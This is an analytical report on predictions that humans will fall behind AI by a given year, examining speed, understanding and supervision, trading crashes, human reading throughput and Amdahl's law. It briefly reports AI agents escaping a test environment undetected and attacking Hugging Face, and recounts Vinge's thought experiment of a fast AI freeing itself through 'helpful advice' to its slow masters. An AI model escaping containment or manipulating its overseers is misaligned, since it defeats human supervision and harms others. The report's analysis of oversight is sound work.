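# Claims that the human mind will be unable to keep pace with AI by a given year, and how to evaluate them

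## Claims that humans will fall behind AI by a given year

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, predicted that technical progress would become so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He set the date at 2045. His is probably the best known of many predictions that people will be unable to keep up with artificial intelligence (AI) by a given year. A British mathematician made one in 1965. In the autumn of 2026, a historian, a safety researcher and the chief AI officer of Meta each made a similar prediction. They disagree about the year and, less obviously, about what will happen in it.

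In this report, a *dated claim* is a statement that humans will be unable to keep pace with AI by a named year or within a named number of years. Keeping pace means matching AI in some stated respect: speed, performance, understanding, supervision or adaptation. How to evaluate a dated claim depends much on which of these the speaker means, and many speakers don't specify.

Kurzweil's sentence and his year come from adjacent answers in a Q&A about his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The sentence also appears in an interview of Kurzweil by Glenn Reynolds, who ran the blog InstaPundit. The Foresight Institute reported the interview, the blog Isegoria copied the passage, and by 8 September a commenter at Econlib (2005) had called Kurzweil "overly optimistic".

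In those answers, Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would match and then pass human intelligence within a quarter century, so by about 2030. He called this "just the precursor". Machines would next redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, until people without enhancement could no longer follow. The date 2045 applies only to this last step, and he reached it by extending growth curves in computing. He has kept the two steps separate since. On Science Friday, while promoting a later book, he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can do.

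### AI models, agents, superintelligence and the singularity

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. The trained model takes in text or images and returns text, images or computer code. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) applied the term to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter.

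An agent is a model that can act. Software around the model lets it run programs, open web pages or send messages, then feeds the results back to it and repeats the cycle, so that it can work through a long task without a person directing each step. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the word more loosely. In an October 2026 interview with Czech Television, he said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it chooses whether to cut a salad or kill somebody, whereas an agent can make its own decisions and come up with new ideas (reported in ČT24's *„Jsme krávy budoucnosti,“ míní historik Harari. Varuje před AI migranty*).

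Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) describes superintelligence as AI systems that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field. Common Dreams, covering the same story, adds that the system improves itself, which is a large further requirement. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, had earlier separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog experience without gaining any human insight.

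There is no agreed test for whether humans have fallen behind AI. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI among others, announced that superintelligence had arrived. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied within hours that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Both men could be right about the facts but mean different things by "superintelligence".

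"Singularity" has been used in at least three senses. In a conversation recalled by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of history "approaching some essential singularity", and he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress getting faster and faster. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word for the arrival of intelligence greater than human, after which the old ways of predicting the world stop working. *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book, defines the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In this account, growth would remain mathematically finite and would look like a rupture only to "unenhanced biological humanity".

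The years Vinge and Kurzweil give for the singularity refer to different events. What Vinge calls the singularity is closer to what Kurzweil calls the precursor, and their dates for that event are not far apart.

### Seven claims from 1965 to 2026

The argument behind most of these predictions goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to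 tell them how to keep it under control.

Vinge took up the idea in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years, so to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity" he gave a date range, a precaution few of his successors have taken. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

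The claims of 2026 come mostly from interviews and social media posts, and their exact wording can be hard to find. Musk's is short and clear, and *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces it in order to dispute it. Harari's changed within weeks. Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence* records that he told a British podcast in September, "In 10 years, we could be the cows". In the Czech interview in October, he changed ten years to ten to twenty and "could" to "will". He means that cows don't know that a financial system governs their lives, and that people will be in the same position with a financial system made by AI. NDTV Profit carries his summary of this argument in English.

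News reports said that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, warned that research would move faster than people could keep up. "Keep up" is the reporters' phrase. Wang's closest statement in his own words, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, is about understanding and monitoring. According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he was responding to a claim by a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude.

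The last claim comes from an open letter that Nikola Jurkovic published to his family on Thanksgiving. Jurkovic is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes parts of the letter but paraphrases the sentence about 2027, so the table gives the claim without quotation marks.

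| Speaker | Date of claim | Wording | Year named | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, in Vinge | 1965 | "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" | Before the end of the twentieth century | "more probable than not" |
| Vinge | March 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023, with 2005 and 2030 as outer bounds | No number; "surprised" if outside the bounds |
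| Kurzweil | 2005 | "so fast that unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it" | 2045 | None |
| Elon Musk, in Marcus | 31 August 2026 | AI will do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | None |
| Yuval Noah Harari, in NDTV Profit | October 2026 | "We are the cows of the future" | Ten to twenty years on: 2036 to 2046 | None |
| Alexandr Wang, in TheWrap | 22 November 2026 | "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor" | None | None; "could" |
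| Nikola Jurkovic, in Faisal | 26 November 2026 | AI systems could surpass the smartest humans (paraphrase) | As early as 2027 | None for this event |

The final cell needs explaining because Jurkovic's letter gives several probabilities. He wrote that unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down, the odds that AI will have wiped people out or taken power from them by the end of 2030 are roughly "a coin toss". He also gave a 5 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover or a bad breakdown of everyday life by the end of 2027. Neither figure is a probability that AI overtakes the smartest humans in 2027. A reader could easily attach the coin toss to 2027, a forecast Jurkovic never made. He called the numbers personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

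Good's probability applies only to somebody building the machine. He infers from his argument that human intelligence would then fall far behind, and he gives no separate probability for that.

### The parts of a dated claim

A complete claim would specify which humans fall behind which AI, in what respect, in which fields, by when, with what probability, and under what conditions. None of the seven claims in the table specifies all of these. The rows for Kurzweil and Wang have different gaps.

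| Part | Kurzweil, 2005 | Wang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans | Those with "unenhanced" intelligence | "humans", with or without AI tools left open |
| Which AI | Machine intelligence that redesigns itself | AI that vastly outperforms the best humans |
| In what respect | Ability to "follow" progress, undefined | Ability to "understand or monitor" |
| In which fields | Technical progress as a whole | "Nearly every field" |
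| By when | 2045 | Missing |
| How probable | Missing | Missing |
| On what conditions | Missing | Partly given: the industry stays on its "default path" |

Unlike most people who make such claims, Kurzweil says which humans he means. His prediction for 2045 is about "unenhanced" humans, and the word matters because he expects the nonbiological part of human thinking to predominate by the 2030s. Quoting him without it turns his claim into a prediction about all of humanity, which he did not make. He gives no probability, probably deliberately. He holds that single projects are unpredictable but that the overall course of information technology "can nonetheless be dependably anticipated", so he has little reason to hedge the date.

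The year in his claim has no definite meaning until "follow" is defined. To follow technical progress could mean understanding each new device, contributing to the next one, or just knowing roughly what is going on. In the first sense, no single person could follow all technical progress in 2005. In the third, people might manage it well past 2045 by reading good newspapers.

Wang's wording, by contrast, is fairly specific, but he gives no year. He says "understand or monitor", and monitoring could be checked, at least in a given laboratory. The phrase "over the next year" in his post refers to the period in which human decisions will matter most, not to when people will fall behind. He also treats the outcome as avoidable. After the backlash, Lichtenberg reports, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its own model, Muse. His statement is therefore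 a conditional warning, and he would not be wrong if the industry changed course and people kept up.

A forecast can specify nearly every part of such a claim. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a threshold called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. This definition specifies which humans are being compared with AI, in what field and in what respect. All of the forecasters think a company will likely reach the threshold in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. "Likely" is vague, but the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given a 50 per cent probability of reaching it before 2029.

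### "AI will exceed humans" and "humans cannot keep up"

The forecast from Lifland and colleagues makes a precise prediction about which of two research teams a company would prefer. It does not address whether people could still understand or check the automated team's findings, or stop the team, so it is not a dated claim in the sense defined above.

One can settle a claim that AI will exceed humans at a task by a given year by comparing the AI's results with those of the best people. The claim that humans cannot keep up adds that people will fail to match, understand or supervise the machines, and will continue to fail however hard they study and however well they organise themselves. Supporting this second claim requires evidence about people, because rising AI ability alone supports only the first.

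A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best programs have since far surpassed human players. People still know the rules, can tell who won, and use the programs to study. Harari told ČT24 that humans will lose control of the financial system just as they lost control of chess, but in chess they lost only the ability to beat the best programs. His forecast about finance also assumes that people will be unable to grasp the new system at all, which the chess result does not show.

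Of the seven well-known predictions in the table, two are dated claims in the strict sense, because Kurzweil and Harari each assert a human limit and give a year for it. Good, Musk and Jurkovic give a date for a comparison between AI and humans, and Wang asserts a human limit without dating it. Vinge is a borderline third case. His thirty years apply to the creation of superhuman intelligence, and he expects the runaway "beyond any hope of control" shortly afterwards, without giving a date.

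The inference also fails in the other direction, because people could lose track of machines no smarter than they are if the machines produced enough. Vinge recognized this possibility but did not count it as his singularity. He wrote that without superhuman minds, fast progress would leave "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

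## Five meanings of keeping pace

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person can, but people understand why its answers are right, can check them by hand, and can stop using it. So "humans can't keep pace with calculators" is true if it refers to speed and false if it refers to understanding or supervision.

Someone who makes a dated claim could mean at least five things by keeping pace, and people could fail at each of them separately.

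| Sense | People keep pace if they can | What would show failure | Has it happened in some field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | do the same work in the same time | AI finishes first against every human competitor | Yes: arithmetic, fast stock trading |
| Performance | do the work as well | The best people's results are worse than AI's, even with extra time | Yes: chess |
| Understanding | grasp why a result holds, beyond knowing that it does | Specialists study a result at length and still can't explain it | Perhaps: some sudden market moves |
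| Supervision | detect and correct errors in time | Serious harm is complete before people, or safeguards they set up, stop it | Yes, in single incidents |
| Adaptation | adjust their skills, rules and institutions as fast as AI changes their circumstances | The backlog of unfinished adjustment grows with each new change | Not clearly |

Supervision depends on timing as well as ability. Suppose people need time *d* to detect an error and time *c* to correct it, and the error does serious harm after time *h*. Supervision works if *d* + *c* < *h*. Faster machines usually shorten *h*, but people can shorten *d* and *c* by installing an automatic stop in advance. A fuse, for example, cuts off a short circuit without anyone having to react. It seems right to count the fuse as human supervision if people chose its limit, know what it does and can change it.

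### How the senses come apart

A chess player who loses to an engine has fallen behind it in performance, but she can usually understand many of its moves afterwards.

The head of a hospital is worse off in both respects and still in charge. She supervises surgeons and radiologists whose work she couldn't do herself. She asks for second opinions, looks at how patients fare, and removes people who make too many mistakes. This method depends very little on her own medical skill, but it does require independent checks and visible outcomes. It would fail if all the specialists made the same mistake, if they covered for one another, or if the results took thirty years to show.

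In automated trading, humans fell behind machines in speed years ago. The people in charge may understand a program perfectly and still be too slow to step in. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in millisecond-by-millisecond stock prices from 2006 to 2011. The study included only events shorter than 1.5 seconds, because its purpose was to look beyond typical human reaction times. The paper finds an abrupt change to a market in which only machines take part, below about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes.

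People can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. The owner of a trading program can often write its rules on a page, but it is much harder to understand how thousands of such programs affect each other. *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading* cites evidence that "even relatively 'dumb' bots may give rise to complex interactions". The causes of very fast price moves are still disputed, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares episodes from 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021. One possible cause is the behaviour of human traders.

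### Two market failures and a late rule

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, described a 12.75-point fall that day, in roughly 500 milliseconds, in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The fall set off an automatic rule that stopped trading for five seconds, so the halt did not depend on a person, who could not have decided that quickly.

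CME Group (2010) says the five-second pause led to the recovery by letting participants enter, change or cancel orders. CME built the mechanism and so had an interest in crediting it, but slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) also date the rebound from the pause. Many of the participants who used the pause were probably programs. The pause also covered only one contract, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second liquidity crisis began at about the same minute.

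Explaining the crash took much longer. The US futures regulator's page, CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, lists preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Supervision of the E-Mini had worked, at least partly, long before anyone understood what had gone wrong. The market for US government bonds had a similar jolt on 15 October 2014. Officials examined trading data for individual participants and found no "clear, single cause", according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. They may have failed to understand the event, or it may simply have had several causes.

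The trading firm Knight Capital had the opposite experience on 1 August 2012, when a fault simple enough to explain in a paragraph cost it over $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained old, unused code that had relied on a counter to stop it when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. In July 2012 a technician forgot to copy an update to one of eight servers. On 1 August, a setting that Knight had reused for the new software switched on the old code on that server. With no working counter, the server kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

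Knight's staff had time to act on the error. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning it, but nobody acted on them. When trading started, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The firm hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and its main monitoring screen relied entirely on people but didn't show them the limits. In its order, the SEC blames speed in part, because without proper controls it can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The SEC also calls it essential that risk management functions "keep pace". Here the phrase has the supervision sense, and the remedy is better controls rather than people who can trade 1,500 times a second.

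Supervision of AI agents has also failed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped undetected from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. This case is more worrying than Knight's because the agents coordinated with one another. But a dated claim in this sense would need to show that people will be unable to supervise such systems from some year onwards, and a single failure doesn't show that.

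Failure to adapt is harder to observe. In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted the rule that Knight later broke, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Knight's controls were still inadequate more than a year later, and SEC (2013) describes the case against Knight as the first enforcement action under the rule. The institutions adjusted slowly, but a single late rule can't show that they were failing to keep pace. That would require evidence that delays accumulated over successive changes. Society's rate of adjustment also changes. Vinge remarked in 1993 that ideas that once took decades to enter the culture now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

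### Which sense Kurzweil, Vinge and Harari need

Kurzweil's 2005 claim that unenhanced people will be unable to "follow" progress is mainly about speed. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes a passage in which he asks whether there is a point at which humans can't "think fast enough to keep up", and answers, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so." He then imagines scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour. Their speed alone would give them only about six weeks of work in that hour. Reaching a century also requires a bold claim about performance, that a scientist who is a thousand times smarter is equal to a thousand scientists.

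By 2024 Kurzweil's emphasis had moved. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that the word "singularity" captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence", which is the understanding sense of keeping pace. He then predicts that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". So he expects people without enhancement to lose understanding, but humanity as a whole to adapt. He doesn't consider the loss of understanding complete, having argued in 2005 that people can have "meaningful insights" into what follows the singularity, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there.

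Vinge's runaway would be a failure of supervision. It would also involve some loss of understanding, because he thought people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He didn't think speed alone was enough, since he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever reach human insight.

Harari's claim requires understanding to fail, and supervision to fail as a result. It depends little on speed. His confidence has varied. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI* reports that in August 2026, before the two interviews already described, he told The Economist that a position like that of cows and chickens is "likely to be our position in ten years". He describes a total failure, which he calls "the collective dementia of humankind" in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*.

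### One person, a profession, a civilisation

No doctor understands all of medicine, but for most established treatments someone can explain why they work, or at least what the evidence is, and other doctors know how to find that person. Doctors collectively understand far more than any one of them does. One person's inability to follow an AI's work is therefore weak evidence that their profession can't follow it, and weaker evidence that civilisation can't.

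Speaking in 2024 at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Harari guessed that perhaps one per cent of people really understand the financial system, and asked what would happen if the number fell to zero. The Sociable's *AI in the Financial System Could Be 'The End of Democracy'* reports his answer that a public unable to understand financial decisions could no longer hold anyone accountable for them. If his guess is right, 99 per cent of people already don't understand the system, but they have some protection because voters, courts and journalists can question the one per cent who do. Losing those last experts would matter much more than any earlier fall of one percentage point, and Harari is right to treat it as a different kind of problem.

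His evidence, though, is often about individuals. "No human banker can remember all the transactions of the bank," he says in Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*, whereas an AI banker can. But no banker could do that in the age of paper ledgers either, and banks managed by keeping written records. His comparison with cows assumes what he needs to prove, because cows have no collective understanding of finance to lose. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney pointed out that a similar comparison, with insects, implies that any attempt to understand minds beyond the singularity is hopeless. The dispute is over whether that comparison is a good one.

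Counting experts can also overstate how much a profession understands. If every trading program has an owner who understands it, but nobody understands how the programs interact, a list of specialists would not reveal the gap.

Claims with a specific year also differ in how many fields they cover. People have fallen behind in arithmetic, chess and sub-second trading, where the rules are clear and results come quickly. This is some evidence about similar fields, but poor evidence about diplomacy or raising children. A claim that people will fall behind in just one field could still be important if everything else depends on that field, which is presumably why Harari picks finance.

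Another meaning concerns whether the gap keeps growing. Kurzweil describes nonbiological intelligence as doubling in capability every year while biological intelligence stays "essentially fixed in capacity". At that rate, machines would become about a thousand times more capable every ten years, and *The Singularity is Near* puts the nonbiological part of human intelligence at "trillions of trillions of times" the unaided part by 2100. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Superintelligence*, is confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, but considers it "far from certain" that they can build AI *wildly* smarter, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times more powerful can handle only about ten more items.

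If the gap is fixed, people can build a safeguard once and leave it alone. If the gap in speed is widening, an automatic safeguard makes it less dangerous. At Knight's rate of trading, a supervisor who took ten minutes to find the off switch would let through roughly 900,000 trades, and twice as many if the machine were twice as fast. A rule that halted the program after 10,000 trades would let through 10,000 at any speed. A widening gap in understanding would be worse, because people have to know which quantity to limit. Harari's claim doesn't require a widening gap, since the gap between people and cows leaves cows badly off even though it isn't growing noticeably.

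### From speed to loss of control

Confusing these senses makes a bad argument look like a good one:

1. AI does this work far faster than any human.
2. Someone who works far more slowly than AI cannot keep pace with it.
3. People who cannot keep pace with AI cannot understand or correct it.
4. Therefore people cannot understand or correct AI.

Philosophers call this mistake equivocation, which means that a phrase changes its meaning partway through an argument. No single meaning of "keeping pace" makes both the second and third premises true. If it means matching AI's speed, the second premise is true, but the calculator is a counterexample to the third. If it means understanding AI and being able to correct it, the third premise is trivially true, but the second is false because people understand and correct calculators.

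Hardly anyone sets the argument out in four lines. The change in meaning is easier to miss when one writer gives evidence about one sense of "keeping pace" and another draws a conclusion about a different sense. Reporters made this confusion more likely when they changed Wang's "understand or monitor" to "keep up", because their readers could take any figure about the speed of AI research as support for what he said.

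Speed can still matter to supervision if a further premise connects the two. Vinge offers one in a thought experiment where you are locked in a house. Your masters think a million times more slowly than you do, so they experience about 32 seconds for every year you live through. He argues that over a few years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

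The prisoner's speed gives it plenty of time to plan, but the escape also requires its masters to act on advice whose consequences they can't foresee. Speed doesn't make them do that, and they could leave the advice unread for a century. Vinge's general reply to proposals for restraint is that they wouldn't, because the competitive advantages of automation are so great that whoever holds back loses to somebody who doesn't. He may well be right, and most of the argument depends on this premise. The evidence for it has to come from how companies and governments behave, not from processor speed.

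Harari argues that people who don't understand a system come to depend on AI to run it, and can then lose the ability to supervise it. Mint's *Harari's warning* summarises the steps: finance is already too complex for most people, so they let AI make more of the decisions; AI then creates still more complex products; and after a crash, bewildered policymakers may have no choice but to do what AI says. The Flash Crash is a partial counterexample, because the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini before anyone knew the cause. But that pause affected one contract for five seconds, and nobody can stop an entire financial system for five months while investigators work out what happened. Harari's argument is therefore stronger for finance as a whole than for any single market.

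## The argument from the slowness of human thinking

When Kurzweil asked whether people can think fast enough to keep up, he raised a worry that doesn't depend on AI being especially clever. As an argument, it runs:

1. Human throughput, the amount of information a person can take in, process or put out per unit of time, is low and nearly fixed.
2. AI throughput is high and rising.
3. To keep pace with AI, people must process what it produces.
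4. Therefore people will fall behind.

The claims about human and AI throughput are mostly right, although the best-known numbers can mislead. The weakest premise is that people must process everything AI produces. They can check a sample instead, as the owner of a chain of bakeries tastes only a few loaves. Whether a sample is enough depends on what could be wrong with the rest.

No year follows from these premises either. Anyone who wants one has to add a growth rate and a threshold.

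### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, they averaged over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. They put the input to the senses at about a billion bits per second, based on an estimated 270 bits per second from each cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, and six million cones in one eye. On these numbers, people act on about one bit in every hundred million that reach them.

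Bits measure how far a message narrows down the possibilities. A message with probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits, a definition that *Interactive Inference* (2025) credits to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, a one-in-eight outcome carries three, and a message that everyone could have guessed carries almost none.

Typing conveys few bits per second because English is so predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits, but a letter in English carries only 1 to 1.5, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*. Someone typing 90 words a minute, at five letters a word, types 7.5 letters a second. At 1.3 bits per letter, that is just under 10 bits per second.

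The measure also leaves out anything that makes no difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the outcome, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The article also points out that existing estimates come from people using natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so they don't settle what a brain implant could do.

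The result therefore depends on what the researcher counts. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) describes experiments on reaction times instead, in which each extra bit in a sequence slowed people's reactions by 32 milliseconds. That is about 31 bits per second, ignoring the fixed part of every reaction. These estimates differ by a factor of four, but the difference hardly matters here, since even 40 bits per second is slow.

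*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They say the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of a person's information throughput. They may well be right about movement, but reading an AI's report and deciding whether to trust it is deliberate work, so the objection does little to show that human supervisors can keep pace with AI.

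An older worry about information theory is a stronger objection. Shannon was uneasy about careless uses of the theory outside engineering, and the psychologist Cronbach argued against applying it indiscriminately in psychology. *Information Theory and Cognition* attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that the theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, whereas a thinking person cares about a particular one. A bit rate doesn't measure how much a message matters. The decision to shut down a power station may carry a single bit, and a person who knows when to make it can do so at any throughput.

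### Reading speed and writing speed

Words per minute are a more useful measure than bits for anyone supervising AI. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*. The fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is about 800, only 3.4 times the non-fiction average, and was reached in a laboratory that showed words one at a time in the same place so that readers didn't have to move their eyes. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, people can also follow recorded speech well at up to 275 words a minute. This suggests that the limit has more to do with processing language than with the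 eyes.

AI models write in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026, writes 78.1 tokens per second, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*. That is about 59 words a second, or 3,500 a minute, nearly 15 times the average reading speed. Such figures slightly overstate the models' speed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, for instance, measures output speed only while a model is generating text, which leaves out any wait before the first words.

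Measured the same way as the typist's output, DeepSeek's model produces about 380 bits per second, roughly forty times the typist's rate. This is fairer than comparing a person's 10 bits per second with the billions that a computer chip moves, because most of those bits would not count as information under Zheng and Meister's rules.

The larger advantage comes from running many copies. A model that writes 75 words a second, somewhat faster than DeepSeek's, produces 4,500 words a minute, about 19 times human reading speed. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If they all wrote continuously at that rate, keeping up with their output would take about 567,000 people reading around the clock, or 2.4 million reading 40 hours a week.

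Agents don't write continuously. In a study of Anthropic's own workforce, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 per cent of the elapsed time waiting for new instructions from people, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. In the study itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. This is far less than 19 full-time readers per agent, but still too much for someone who has other work to do. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

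AI output also keeps rising, and it can do so without individual models getting faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion saved changes to code in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

AI can produce more text without doing more useful work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. So people still have reason to check what the models write.

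### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

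Suppose a job takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours of that work 50 times faster. The AI's part then takes 1.6 hours and the human part still takes 20, for a total of 21.6. The job is done 4.6 times faster, and the human part takes up 93 per cent of the time. Even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce the total to 20 hours, a speed-up of five times.

People who expect humans to fall behind can cite the 93 per cent, since it shows everybody waiting for the humans, and people who doubt that AI will race away can cite the limit of five. Both are right, and Anthropic makes both points. It says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code, and that more intelligence doesn't let anyone find out early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election sooner than a constitution allows.

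The limit of five applies only if people keep doing all 20 hours of their part of the work. If the company hands 15 of those hours to AI as well, at the same speed, the job takes 6.9 hours and is more than 14 times faster than at the start. Doubling the speed of the AI instead would save only 0.8 of an hour. As AI gets faster, a company gains more by cutting the human part and less by speeding up the AI further. This gives some support to Vinge's view of competition, although it shows only that companies have an incentive to cut the human part.

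There is some evidence that progress speeds up less than staff do. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its report on 5 November 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Under Amdahl's law, this would happen if 55 per cent of the work had become 12 times faster and the rest hadn't changed.

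METR doesn't offer that explanation, and a simpler one is that the staff were wrong. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the informal polls very weak evidence. It also put the true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and said that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful. The 55 per cent is therefore an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

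Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses about five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, while Anthropic's statements imply something like 40 times. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up doubles the overall pace if it applies to 62.5 per cent of the work, and a fortyfold speed-up does so if it applies to 51 per cent. Below 50 per cent, no speed-up of the staff would be enough. A modest disagreement about how much of research has to wait for experiments, computers or other people can therefore lead to enormously different forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

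### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests that each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. The company did not limit its developers' use of AI tools, so this is close to a best case for AI.

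The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. They don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

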